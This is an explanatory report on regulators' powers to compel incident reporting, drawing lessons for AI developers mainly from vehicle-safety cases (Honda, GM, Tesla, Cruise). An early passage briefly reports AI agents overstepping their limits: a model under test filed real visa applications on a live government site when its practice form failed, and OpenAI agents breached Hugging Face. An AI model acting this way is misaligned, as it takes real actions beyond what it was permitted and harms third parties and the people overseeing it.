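# Compelling AI developers to report safety incidents: regulatory powers and how firms respond

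## Why regulators compel incident data, and where the data gets lost

Incident reporting rules require a company to tell a public authority when its product has hurt someone, or has failed in a way that could have. Regulators of cars, medicines, medical devices and workplaces have relied on such rules for decades, and legislators in the European Union, California and New York have recently written versions for the developers of advanced AI. The rules exist because regulators seldom see a product fail, while the company is much better placed to see it and often has good reasons not to disclose it.

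### What the firm knows

*Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004) explains that firms gain their information advantage over regulators through ordinary business. A manufacturer tests its own products, hears complaints from customers and workers, and understands its own production process. Outsiders can try to reproduce this knowledge, but usually at great expense. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted to establish that cigarette makers were adding nicotine, its chemists ran hundreds of tests on tobacco, paper and filters and found nothing useful. The agency learned much more from the industry's own documents, including patent applications in which tobacco companies advertised their ability to control nicotine levels.

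Staying silent about an incident does a firm almost no harm, while disclosing it can bring lawsuits, a recall, lost customers or stricter rules, and the firm can't take the information back. Disclosure may also hurt the firm's competitors, since what a regulator learns about one company's product often applies to its competitors' products.

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general AI models. Several laws identify these companies by how much computation they use in training. Incidents can occur before a product is released, because staff test new models and use them for work inside the company, a practice that *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) calls internal deployment.

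Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, recounts one such case, which Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. A model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them. Anthropic itself told the government about the episode, and there was no customer who could have complained. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the public learned of other recent incidents, such as the breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, only through independent research and through disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026)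 points out that regulators don't even have an independent way to find out which internal systems exist.

### The terms of a reporting rule

An incident is an event in which a product caused harm, or behaved in a way that its maker did not intend and that could have caused harm. A near miss is an incident that could have caused serious harm but did not.

Definitions differ on whether an incident must involve actual harm. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* says it must, and calls a potential danger a "hazard", a category that would probably include the visa applications. The US National Transportation Safety Board uses a wider definition for aviation, where certain malfunctions are reportable even if nobody gets hurt. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) gives the example of a turbine engine that throws debris anywhere other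 than out of the exhaust. The choice of definition makes a large difference to what a regulator receives. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) analyzed 5.9 million reports from English hospitals. In 70% of them the patient had come to no harm, so a rule limited to actual harm would have excluded most of the reports.

The US car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), uses its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* to make named companies report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver-assistance systems.

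- The **trigger** is the event or fact that obliges a firm to report. For NHTSA it is a crash in which the system was in use at any time within 30 seconds of the impact.
- The **harm threshold** is the amount of injury or damage that must occur before a report is due. For driver-assistance systems, the crash must involve a death, a trip to hospital, an air bag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user.
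- The **reporting clock** is the time allowed, and the moment from which it runs. Companies have five days for the most severe crashes, and the count starts when the company receives notice of the crash.
- The **denominator** is the measure of use (miles, patients, model runs) that turns a count of incidents into a rate. NHTSA's order has none. Companies need not state how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel.

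### Five powers

NHTSA's order imposes a standing duty on firms to report every event of a defined kind without being asked. A major advantage is that it binds all firms. If reporting were voluntary, Coglianese and colleagues argue, the regulator would hear mostly from firms with favorable news. Under the order, however, the regulator learns only about events that fit a definition it wrote in advance, and only if the firm noticed them.

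Regulators can also ask for periodic totals, such as the number of injury claims per quarter for each product. Totals take little work to process, and a sudden jump in one product line is easy to spot. They can also provide the denominator for an incident rate. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), for example, collects production figures for listed chemicals. But a regulator can't tell from a total of 30 cases what went wrong in any of them.

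To see internal correspondence and test results, a regulator may need an information demand, a legally binding request to a named firm for documents, data or testimony, such as a subpoena. This power reaches deepest into a firm's records, and American courts have upheld demands as broad as "all documents" on a subject. It is also slow and easy to obstruct. An agency needs authority from Congress to use it, which the FDA lacked when it was preparing its tobacco rules, and a determined firm can hold up a subpoena in review for long periods. More importantly, the regulator has to know what to ask, because firms tend to answer only the precise question.

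In an inspection, officials look for themselves, so they can find records that the firm overlooked or chose not to send. But inspections need skilled staff and sometimes a warrant, and they cover only the sites and dates that the inspectors pick. The regulator must also know there is something to inspect, which is difficult with AI systems that a company uses only internally.

Finally, a law can open a firm's data to outside researchers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists logs of users' interactions, safety incident reports and internal evaluation results as data that AI companies have but independent researchers lack. Some companies partner with academics, but they often require approval before publication. With a legal right of access, researchers could search for patterns that neither the firm nor the regulator had thought of, though only in the data the firm had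 kept and handed over.

### From event to public record

None of these powers yields a complete record. In *Occupational Injury and Illness Surveillance*, Azaroff, Levenstein and Wegman (2002) described a series of filters that cause official US figures to miss so many workplace injuries. Some cases drop out at each filter between the workplace and the published statistics, and those that get through are more severe. The model also applies well to products. For an incident to appear in the public record, the firm must detect it, classify it as reportable and file a report on time, and the regulator must check the report and publish it.

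Incident data can be lost from the start if nothing records the event. For example, many driver-assistance systems store little data about whether the automation was on when the car crashed.

A firm must also learn of an incident before it can report it. Privately owned cars do not always transmit crash data to the manufacturer, which may hear nothing unless the owner gets in touch. According to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio two weeks late, from a social media post, and of another in Philadelphia a month late, when federal investigators contacted the company. NHTSA warns that a firm with better telemetry (data sent remotely from the vehicle) may report more crashes simply because it detects more of them. Consumer Reports wants the order to state that a firm with the technical means to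 monitor its vehicles has a duty to identify and report incidents. AI services have a similar gap. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

Classification is harder to observe from outside because it happens in someone's head or in an internal policy, but hospitals provide good evidence on it. In *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) checked whether hospitals had captured harm events that it had already identified among Medicare patients. TechTarget puts the share missed at 49%, down from 86% in HHS OIG's 2012 findings. In many cases, staff did not consider the event to be harm, often because the hospital used a narrow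 definition. Some apparent failures to detect harm were therefore decisions about how to classify it.

Firms can also deliberately distort what counts as an incident. Azaroff and colleagues describe a plastics plant where a manager recorded only injuries that required hospitalization, cost more than $200 to treat or led to three doctor's appointments. At a baseball-cap factory, managers kept the count down by adding new injuries to the reports of old ones. AI developers reporting in good faith will also have to decide how to count incidents, because there is no settled rule on whether a failure that recurs across many users is one incident or many.

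Firms may fail to report even events that they have recorded and that the rules plainly cover. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* followed 94 harm events that hospitals had recorded. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of them to an outside authority, but the hospitals reported only 5. The sample is small, but it strongly suggests widespread non-compliance.

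Reporting rules can also allow data to arrive late, which is a milder form of loss. If a company must report a fatal crash within five days of learning about it, but only learns about it two weeks after the crash, it can report on the nineteenth day and still meet the deadline.

Regulators have limited capacity to check the reports they receive. NHTSA's defects office had 57 employees for some 35,000 complaints a year, or more than 600 per person, according to figures from 2010 that Cho, DeMiguel and Hwang quote. The agency's crash order requires companies to file information even if they haven't verified it, and doesn't require them to gather more. Reports therefore arrive quickly, but with many blanks and some errors.

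Omissions are a worse problem than errors because a regulator can rarely show that a firm has left something out, though it can easily see when a firm has sent nothing. US law already required chemical companies to give the EPA their studies of toxic substances, with fines of up to $25,000 a day if they didn't. The EPA then offered a five-year amnesty, as Coglianese and colleagues recount, and companies came forward with 11,000 old studies that they had never disclosed. The legal duty and the threat of fines had not been enough to make companies hand over these studies, and the agency had not known that companies were holding them.

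More information is lost at publication, because firms can ask a regulator to withhold confidential business information, meaning material that rivals could use. In NHTSA's crash data, they can request this for three fields: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of the crash. If NHTSA withholds all three, readers can tell that a crash took place but not much about why.

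### Two invented firms

Suppose two firms sell the same kind of product under the same rule, and every event in the table below meets the rule's definition.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Reportable events that happened | 200 | 100 |
| Share that the firm detects | 50% | 80% |
| Events detected | 100 | 80 |
| Share of those that the firm classifies as reportable | 40% | 90% |
| Reports filed | 40 | 72 |

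Firm B had half as many events but filed nearly twice as many reports, so anyone who sees only the bottom row will conclude that B is the more dangerous firm.

The number of reports a firm files is *R = N × d × c*, where *N* is the number of reportable events, *d* is the share the firm detects and *c* is the share of detected events it classifies as reportable. Firm A has 200 reportable events and reports 20% of them (0.5 × 0.4), or 40. Firm B has 100 and reports 72% (0.8 × 0.9), or 72. Under-reporting, the gap between reportable events and reports filed, is therefore 160 for A and 28 for B. The regulator receives only *R* and has to guess how many events went unreported, so it cannot rank firms by raw counts.

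Dividing incident counts by miles driven corrects for fleet size, but not for how hard each firm looks for incidents. If each firm's products covered 10 million miles, the reported rates would be 4 per million miles for A and 7.2 for B, while the true rates would be 20 and 10. A would still look safer than B, even though its true rate is twice as high. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has rightly asked NHTSA to require standardized mileage figures, since a large fleet otherwise looks worse than a small one.

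Real hospital data show much the same pattern as the invented firms. Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, expected well-led hospital units to have fewer drug errors. Across eight units, she found higher detected error rates where staff rated their unit and its nurse manager more highly, and concluded that the rate depended on willingness to report as well as on errors made. Eight units is a very small sample, but Howell and colleagues studied 148 English hospital trusts and found no significant association between reports per 100 admissions and mortality. Trusts whose staff thought that management punished people for incidents reported somewhat less, though the correlation was weak (−0.18). Mortality is a crude measure of safety, so the lack of association with it doesn't prove that the reports contain no information about safety. Based on their findings,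 Howell and colleagues still advised against judging hospitals by their reporting rates.

A single report can still be very valuable, because one well-described failure is enough to open an investigation. But comparing firms requires *d* and *c* for each of them, and these cannot be estimated from a firm's own reports. HHS OIG could measure what hospitals had missed only because it first found the harm events and then looked for them in the hospitals' systems.

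## Early-warning reports on vehicle defects: Firestone, Honda and General Motors

Since 2003, manufacturers have had to send NHTSA quarterly data on possible defects in vehicles sold in the United States. They must list deaths and injuries and give totals of complaints and claims. Honda left many incidents out of its reports. General Motors (GM) filed thousands of reports on a deadly defect, but NHTSA still missed it.

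The rule grew out of tire failures that led Firestone to recall millions of tires in 2000. The treads could separate, and many of the tires were on Ford Explorers, which were prone to roll over when a tire failed. Glinton (2015) reports in *Honda Fined $70 Million for Underreporting Safety Issues* that the episode led Congress to pass the Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act, which became law on November 1, 2000. The Act required NHTSA to collect data from manufacturers' own files of claims and warranty repairs, because those files might show a pattern of failures early.

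### What manufacturers report

NHTSA put the Act into practice through a regulation called Part 579. NHTSA's *Reporting of Information and Documents About Potential Defects* (2002) requires full reports from larger vehicle makers and from all makers of tires and child seats. Smaller vehicle makers and most equipment makers have to report only incidents involving deaths. The threshold for larger vehicle makers was originally 500 vehicles a year, but for cars and other light vehicles it is now 5,000.

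A large carmaker's quarterly report has these parts:

| Information | Form in which NHTSA receives it |
|---|---|
| Vehicles produced | Number for each model and model year |
| Deaths and injuries | A separate entry for each incident |
| Property damage claims, consumer complaints and warranty claims | Totals for each type of component |
| Reports on failures from dealers | Totals only |
| Reports on failures from employees, company representatives and fleets | Totals, plus copies of the reports |

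NHTSA can use the production figures to calculate rates per vehicle, but not per mile travelled. Manufacturers break the totals down into 24 broad codes, such as "Steering" or "Electrical", and can leave out problems that fit none of them.

They can't leave out deaths and injuries on that ground. Each entry in this list identifies the vehicle and gives the date and state of the incident, the number of people hurt, and the components that allegedly contributed. But a manufacturer has to list an incident only after receiving a claim or notice about it. A "claim" is a written request or demand for relief, such as a lawsuit or a letter asking for compensation. A "notice" is a document that makes no demand but alleges or proves that a possible defect caused the death or injury. It must come from someone other than NHTSA, and media articles don't count.

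A phone call about an injury is neither a claim nor a notice, so the carmaker counts it only in its total for consumer complaints. There is a reasonable case for this distinction. Klein (2014), in *Report on Audit of Certain Aspects of TREAD Act Reporting*, asks whether a carmaker should have to report an injury that somebody mentioned to one of its sales staff at a neighborhood barbecue. But the distinction also makes a firm's compliance depend heavily on how its clerks classify incoming mail.

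Manufacturers have 60 days from the end of the quarter in which they received a claim or notice to report it, so NHTSA may not learn until the end of May about a letter that arrived on January 1. The crash itself may have happened years earlier. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2025) describes a fatal crash in 2017 that led to a lawsuit some 27 months later, and the reporting period could not have begun until that lawsuit.

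### Honda's missing reports

In late 2014 Honda admitted that it had been leaving deaths and injuries out of its reports since the system began. The Department of Transportation put the number at 1,729 over about eleven years. Thomas Klein, a lawyer Honda hired to find out why, interviewed about 20 current and former employees and had a team review some 2,300 files.

Honda's law department kept its injury claims in a database with separate date fields for oral and written claims. If the "written" field had no date, the software didn't pass the file to the office that reported to NHTSA. Staff often opened a file after a phone call and left that field blank. When the customer later sent a letter, nobody filled it in. The staff didn't know that the software relied on the field, and the manuals they used from 2007 never mentioned it.

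Honda also had hundreds of internal codes for what had gone wrong, which the software translated into NHTSA's broad categories. The software dropped files whose codes it did not match to any category. A file coded "lack of anti-lock brakes" went through, for example, but one coded under the general heading "brakes" did not.

Honda's interpretation of the word "notice" greatly increased the number of incidents it left unreported. If a customer phoned about an injury and Honda's investigator then obtained the police report, Honda did not consider that report a notice it had "received", because nobody had sent it unprompted. Using Honda's interpretation, Klein found 431 unreported incidents. His team then reviewed the remaining files again, counting any outside document that suggested the vehicle had caused an injury, however Honda had obtained it, and found another 1,298. Fixing the database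 alone would therefore have recovered only about a quarter of the missing reports.

NHTSA had an early hint of the problem in late 2011 or early 2012, when two of its employees noticed that about half a dozen deaths and injuries in Honda's data on a recall of Takata air bags were missing from the early-warning reports. They phoned Honda to ask why. A Honda official explained that two of the cases involved vehicles too old for the rule and promised to get back to them about the rest.

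Honda then told its clerks to enter every new claim as written, and reviewed just over 100 old files, but it missed the coding fault and many of the older omissions. Nobody at Honda called NHTSA back, and NHTSA didn't follow up. Honda commissioned the full audit only in September 2014, more than two and a half years after it changed its data-entry practice. Klein found that some people in the law department had known more needed to be done, and suggested each may have thought someone else was doing it.

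He saw no sign of deliberate concealment. The same fields were blank in files on pressure washers and rototillers, which the rule doesn't cover, and the omissions were spread across models roughly in line with their sales. This pattern is good evidence that Honda wasn't hiding one particular defect, although it comes from a lawyer working for Honda. It doesn't excuse Honda's silence after 2012, when it knew its reports had been incomplete.

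In a December 2014 settlement with NHTSA, the *Consent Order*, Honda admitted the violations and accepted that its reading of "notice" had been wrong. It paid $35 million for the deaths and injuries it had not reported, roughly $20,000 each. It paid another $35 million for leaving several kinds of warranty claim and customer campaign out of its reports, also since 2003. At the time, $35 million was the legal maximum for a related series of violations, and the administration was asking Congress to raise it to $300 million.

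The order also required Honda to file the missing data, train its staff and pay for two outside audits. Honda had to let the public see the audit reports and gave up the right to withhold any part of them as privileged or as confidential business information.

### General Motors and the ignition switch

The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other GM cars could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, sometimes because the driver's knee had brushed the keys. The engine then cut out, and the power steering, power brakes and air bags stopped working. GM told NHTSA in February 2014 that this was a safety defect. By June 12, 2015, GM's compensation fund had accepted claims for 114 deaths and 229 injuries, according to *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General.

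People inside GM had known about the switch for at least nine years. In March 2005 an employee wrote that a Cobalt had stalled on a highway when their knee hit the key holder. Three months later a customer wrote to GM about the same fault, calling it "a safety/recall issue if there ever was one".

GM passed much of this on to NHTSA. Between 2003 and 2013 it sent about 15,600 field reports (technical accounts of failures) and about 2,000 death and injury reports on the models it later recalled. But it labeled the evidence inconsistently. It filed the 2005 report under "Engine and Engine Cooling", a similar one from 2007 under "Electrical", and a bulletin to dealers about the switch under "Steering". In one fatal Cobalt crash, a Wisconsin state trooper concluded that the switch had probably slipped and prevented the air bags from deploying. GM coded that crash as involving none of the listed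 components, so a search by component would not have found it.

GM also had a separate duty to notify NHTSA within five working days of determining that a vehicle had a safety defect. The rule's weakness is that the five days start only when the firm itself decides there is a defect. According to NHTSA (2014), a GM team met on December 17, 2013 but did not agree to report the defect. It didn't meet again until January 31, when it agreed to report it. GM notified NHTSA on February 7, exactly five working days later. But it admitted in NHTSA's *Consent Order* that its notice was late, and agreed not to delay such meetings in future on the grounds that it hadn't yet found a defect's cause or a remedy.

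GM's guidance on writing may have made it harder for the company to recognize defects. A training presentation from January 2008, an exhibit to NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014), listed "judgment words" that employees should avoid in reports. The list included lurid terms such as "deathtrap" and "rolling sarcophagus", but also "defect", "dangerous", "safety" and "problem". Employees were to write "issue", "condition" or "matter" instead of "problem", and "does not perform to design" instead of "defect".

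GM justified the guidance by saying that reports should contain facts, without speculation or emotional language. Some of the advice was sensible, since the length of a crack is more useful to an engineer than the word "bad". But an employee who followed all of it could describe a hazard in detail without calling it a safety defect, which is what the law required GM to report. It is less clear that the guidance delayed this recall, since employees had already described the switch plainly in 2005 and 2007, before the training.

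GM paid the maximum fine of $35 million for its late notice. It also agreed to pay $7,000 a day for failing to answer NHTSA's questions fully by the deadline, and to disavow the wording guidance in its training. The settlement did not protect it from criminal charges. GM (2014) described the fine as part of an agreement under which it was already reviewing its processes. Its chief executive, Mary Barra, said in the announcement that the company had "learned a great deal from this recall".

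### How NHTSA used the reports

NHTSA considered the Cobalt's air bags in 2007 and again in 2010. The Department of Transportation later said the agency had lacked the data to open a formal investigation either time, but its Office of Inspector General found that NHTSA already had much of what it needed. GM had sent NHTSA the trooper's report in June 2007. Neither of the two employees who reviewed the file noted the possible link between the switch and the air bags.

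That November, a panel at the defects office considered a proposal to investigate air bag failures, which cited 4 deaths, 11 injuries and 29 crashes, and turned it down. Panel members believed the air bags hadn't deployed because the drivers weren't wearing seat belts and the cars had left the road. They asked a staff member to watch for further cases, but that person left in 2008 and nobody took over. In 2012 GM began sending most of its documents in a newer Word format, which NHTSA's text-analysis software couldn't read. Of 13 later field reports that may have concerned the switch, staff read one before the recall.

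Disclosure failed partly because NHTSA was careless, but GM's inconsistent coding also made the pattern harder to find. The auditors did not examine whether GM had told NHTSA everything it knew. Still, more reports would probably not have helped, because NHTSA was overlooking the ones it already had.

The audit found that NHTSA did little to check early-warning data from any manufacturer. The agency had the power to inspect manufacturers' records but had never used it, and the head of its defects office said it relied on the "honor system". Its requests for documents supporting manufacturers' reported totals and their death and injury entries fell from an average of 23 a year in 2006–2009 to 4 a year in 2010–2014, because staff had too much other work. NHTSA discovered in 2004 that a large maker of recreational vehicles wasn't filing required reports, but did nothing until 2014.

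The categories caused problems even when firms filed on time. An average vehicle may have more than 15,000 components, and NHTSA's 24 codes overlap. A firm could report a faulty air bag part in a seat under air bags, seats or electrical system. When manufacturers asked which code to use, NHTSA let them decide. Staff also told the auditors that some firms wrote "strange odor" in field reports to avoid classifying an incident as a fire.

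NHTSA then ran statistical tests on the totals without first working out what the results would look like if there were no defect, so it couldn't distinguish a real warning from random variation. Some staff who interpreted the tests had no training in statistics. The heads of its investigation teams considered the totals of little use, and half of the eight specialists who proposed investigations said they were less likely to rely on early-warning data because it arrived so late. They worked mainly from consumer complaints.

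The copies of field reports seem to be the most useful part of the system, because they can contain a technician's account of what broke and why. It is harder to establish whether early-warning data has led to recalls, because NHTSA uses it alongside complaints and other evidence when deciding what to investigate. The data did support three proposals to investigate the Cobalt and the Saturn Ion, which had the same ignition switch, but none identified the switch as a possible cause. The ignition-switch recall came only when GM reported the defect itself. On this evidence, early-warning data can draw attention to a model that may be defective, but it has been a poor substitute for a firm reporting the defect itself.

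### The rule in 2025 and 2026

The DOT Office of Inspector General made 17 recommendations in 2015, including that NHTSA check how manufacturers assign codes and decide which incidents to report. All were closed by October 2024, more than nine years later. In the meantime, the Office's *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023) made another 12 recommendations about how NHTSA's defects office analyzes and investigates defects.

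The reporting rule has barely changed. In February 2025 NHTSA announced that it would seek a three-year renewal of the Part 579 reports without change. The government has since cut other vehicle rules, but *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a review of those cuts by the law firm Covington, lists none to early-warning reporting.

NHTSA's follow-up inquiries about deaths and injuries rose from 190 a year to an average of 1,719 a year in 2021–2023. Between the same periods, the number of US death and injury incidents that manufacturers reported fell by 42%, from 11,887 a year to 6,892. The fall could reflect fewer injuries, fewer claims or more under-reporting.

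Outsiders still find gaps in reporting that NHTSA then confirms. Eric Hein, who campaigns for guards to stop cars sliding under truck trailers, told the agency that he couldn't find one large trailer manufacturer in its public database. NHTSA checked and found that the company had failed to file production figures and totals for several quarters. Hein also listed seven fatal crashes that he believed trailer makers should have reported. NHTSA concluded that only one may have met the rule's requirements. Four involved trailers that were too old, and in another case there was no evidence that anyone had sent the manufacturer a claim or notice.

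## Crash reports for automated driving: Tesla and Cruise

Early-warning data on defects was too slow for cars that steer themselves, and it didn't identify which vehicles had automated systems. In June 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01 began requiring companies to report crashes involving these systems. The agency now expects about 9,000 new reports a year. But Tesla filed many of its reports months late and withheld its crash descriptions from the public. Cruise, GM's robotaxi company, left the worst part of one crash out of its report.

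### Who must report, and when

US vehicle-safety law lets NHTSA order "any person to file reports or answers to specific questions." Issuing an order was quicker than writing a regulation like Part 579, and NHTSA has since revised the order three times. But the order binds only the companies NHTSA names and serves with it. NHTSA initially served 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech (2021). The service list in NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) includes Ford, Tesla and Waymo, but also Apple and Verizon. A new company has no duty to report until NHTSA adds it to the list.

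The order covers two kinds of technology. A "Level 2" driver-assistance system can steer and control speed at the same time, but the human driver must stay fully engaged. An automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5) performs the whole driving task, at least in some conditions. Tesla sells a Level 2 system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, while Waymo's robotaxis use automated driving systems, which have stricter reporting rules. Companies have sometimes labeled Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, and vice versa, and NHTSA is working with them to correct the data.

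A crash counts if the system was engaged in the 30 seconds before it, so a company can't leave one out just because the system handed control back to the driver a second before impact. NHTSA revised the definition of "engaged" in 2023 (Walters and Watkins, 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*). Under the current order, the term includes failed attempts to switch the system on.

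The order also closes the loophole that Honda's lawyers had found in the word "notice". It defines notice as information from any source and in any form, including media reports and data from the vehicle, whether or not the company has verified it, so a phone call starts the reporting period.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

NHTSA kept the order after the Trump administration took office in 2025 but relaxed several requirements. Some observers had expected the administration to repeal it, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. The table compares the 2021 text with NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on June 16, 2025.

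| | 2021 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment or air bag deployment | One day, with an update on the tenth day | Five days |
| Pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | One day, if the person was involved in any of several ways | Five days, only if a vehicle struck the person |
| Vehicle towed away | One day, for both kinds of system | Five days, for automated driving only |
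| Other automated-driving crashes | All of them, by the 15th of the next month | Same deadline, but only some crashes with property damage |
| Month with nothing to report | Company must file a report saying so | No report |

Air bag and tow-away crashes with no more serious consequence had already moved to a five-day clock in 2023.

The largest loss is probably in driver assistance, where companies don't have to file monthly reports of less serious crashes. Suppose a car using a Level 2 system swerves to avoid a pedestrian, hits a pole and needs a tow truck. In 2021 this crash was reportable on two grounds, but now it is reportable only if an air bag deployed or somebody died or went to hospital.

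Fewer automated-driving crashes dropped out of the reporting requirement. Companies must still report any crash in which damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Below that amount, they must report a crash if their vehicle was the only one involved or if it struck another vehicle or object. They don't have to report a minor crash in which another driver hit a robotaxi.

*Supporting Statements Part A* (Roach, 2026) gives NHTSA's reasons for the changes. Companies had complained that a one-day deadline forced them to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while NHTSA often took several days to follow up. The longer deadline therefore seems to have done little harm. Dropping the monthly "nothing to report" filings is harder to defend, because a company that concealed a crash used to have to make a false statement each month and can now file nothing.

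The savings are modest, at roughly 110 hours a year per company. NHTSA estimates that companies will spend 19,208 hours a year on the order, down from 31,319, at a labor cost of about $2.4 million a year for the entire industry. Consumer Reports criticized NHTSA for excluding some crashes while doing little about under-reporting.

In March 2026 NHTSA proposed to continue collecting the reports for three more years. Most of the 14 comments supported this, but many asked for changes, for example to the definitions of "notice" and "crash" or to how NHTSA publishes the data. In May NHTSA decided to keep the order as it was, with 106 companies on the list. The government is also developing safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). These would be separate from the duty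 to report crashes.

### Tesla's late reports

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an "audit query" to investigate whether Tesla was complying with the order. NHTSA (2025) had found that Tesla submitted numerous crash reports several months or more after the crashes happened. Tesla should have reported most of these crashes within one or five days of learning about them. It sent many of the reports in a single batch and others on a rolling basis. Tesla blamed the delays on a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

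NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla dated September 25, lists more than 120 reports that may have been late. The agency asks when Tesla first received notice of each crash, since the reporting deadline is counted from that point.

NHTSA understood from Tesla's preliminary explanations that faulty communication modules in some cars may have stopped crash information from reaching Tesla. If so, and if nobody else told Tesla about those crashes, its reporting deadline had not started to run. But NHTSA also understood that some of Tesla's data sources had failed to identify incidents as intended, and that Tesla later searched this "older data" for reportable crashes. In those cases Tesla may have had the information all along, much as Honda had injury files that its software failed to pass on. Tesla would then have a much weaker excuse, because the order counts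 vehicle data as notice.

In its September letter, NHTSA also asked Tesla to list every reportable crash that it had learned of from customers' claims but not reported. NHTSA dropped this demand in a revised letter on October 10 and instead asked how Tesla handles complaints and lawsuits, particularly when its own vehicle data doesn't support the customer's account. The new question is easier to answer, but it lets Tesla describe its process without having to look for crashes the process missed. NHTSA did ask about one crash that Tesla hadn't reported, which killed four people and which the agency had read about in *The Independent*.

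Tesla had until November 21, 2025 to respond. Failing to answer fully could cost it up to $27,874 per violation per day, and up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. As of early December 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have announced a finding or a penalty. Outsiders may not learn much from Tesla's answers. In a separate investigation, Tesla claimed confidentiality for one entire response, and NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that no public version exists.

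### Tesla's withheld narratives

NHTSA can refuse a company's request to withhold the automation version, the operating conditions or the narrative as confidential business information. It tells companies to keep their requests narrow and to bracket the parts of a narrative they consider confidential.

Tesla has withheld almost everything it can from the public. The electric-vehicle news site Electrek found that Tesla redacted the narrative in 99.9% of its driver-assistance reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redacted almost none. For a time, Tesla was also the only company running automated vehicles that fully redacted every narrative. EVXL's *Tesla's Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) reports that Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nuro publish detailed accounts.

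When *The Washington Post* sued NHTSA for crash data, Tesla told the court that the data should stay secret because competitors could use it to judge how well each version of its hardware and software performed. This is a plausible reason to withhold the version field, but a much weaker one to withhold a description of which car hit which, especially when Tesla's direct competitors publish theirs. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA safety adviser, told Congress in 2023 that the redactions might go beyond confidential business information, in testimony quoted by Torque News.

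Tesla then changed its practice for robotaxis. In May 2026 the narratives of all 17 crashes it had reported became public, and Electrek concluded that Tesla's automated system was not at fault in most of them. At least two happened while a remote operator was driving the car, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Readers who had only the reports' other fields could easily have blamed the software. By July Tesla had filed four more reports, and Walford (2026) notes in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* that one was formally classed as a remote-operator collision.

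Tesla still redacts its driver-assistance reports, including those on two fatal crashes in October 2025, one in Florida and the other in Arizona. In each, a Model 3 had stopped in a live freeway lane and other vehicles hit it. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, explains that Electrek matched the crashes to Tesla's reports. Tesla confirmed in both reports that driver assistance was engaged and the car was stationary, but it withheld all three fields that might have helped to explain why the car had stopped.

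### What Cruise left out

Tesla kept crash narratives from the public, but NHTSA could still read them. Cruise left a crucial fact out of the narrative it sent to NHTSA.

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath. She was seriously injured.

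Cruise staff met several authorities the next day. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for automated vehicles, said that Cruise had shown it a video that ended when the car first stopped. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency and received the full video ten days after the meeting. Cruise insisted that it had shown the full video.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had played the full video or tried to, but that poor internet connections had probably kept officials in some meetings from seeing it clearly. More than 100 employees already knew about the dragging, but those in the meetings chose to rely on the video and did not mention the dragging aloud. As a result, they let officials leave with a false picture of the crash. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude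 to regulators, and did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them.

Cruise's written reports to NHTSA are clearer evidence because they didn't depend on an internet connection. The one-day report described the collision but not the dragging, which the ten-day update also left out.

| Authority | Action against Cruise |
|---|---|
| California DMV | Suspended its permits for driverless vehicles on October 24, 2023 |
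| California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses ride-hailing and robotaxi services | Suspended its permit to carry passengers in driverless cars; $112,500 penalty in June 2024 |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million penalty in September 2024, plus extra reporting for at least two years |
| Justice Department | $500,000 criminal fine in November 2024, under an agreement to defer prosecution |

In its agreement with the Justice Department, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

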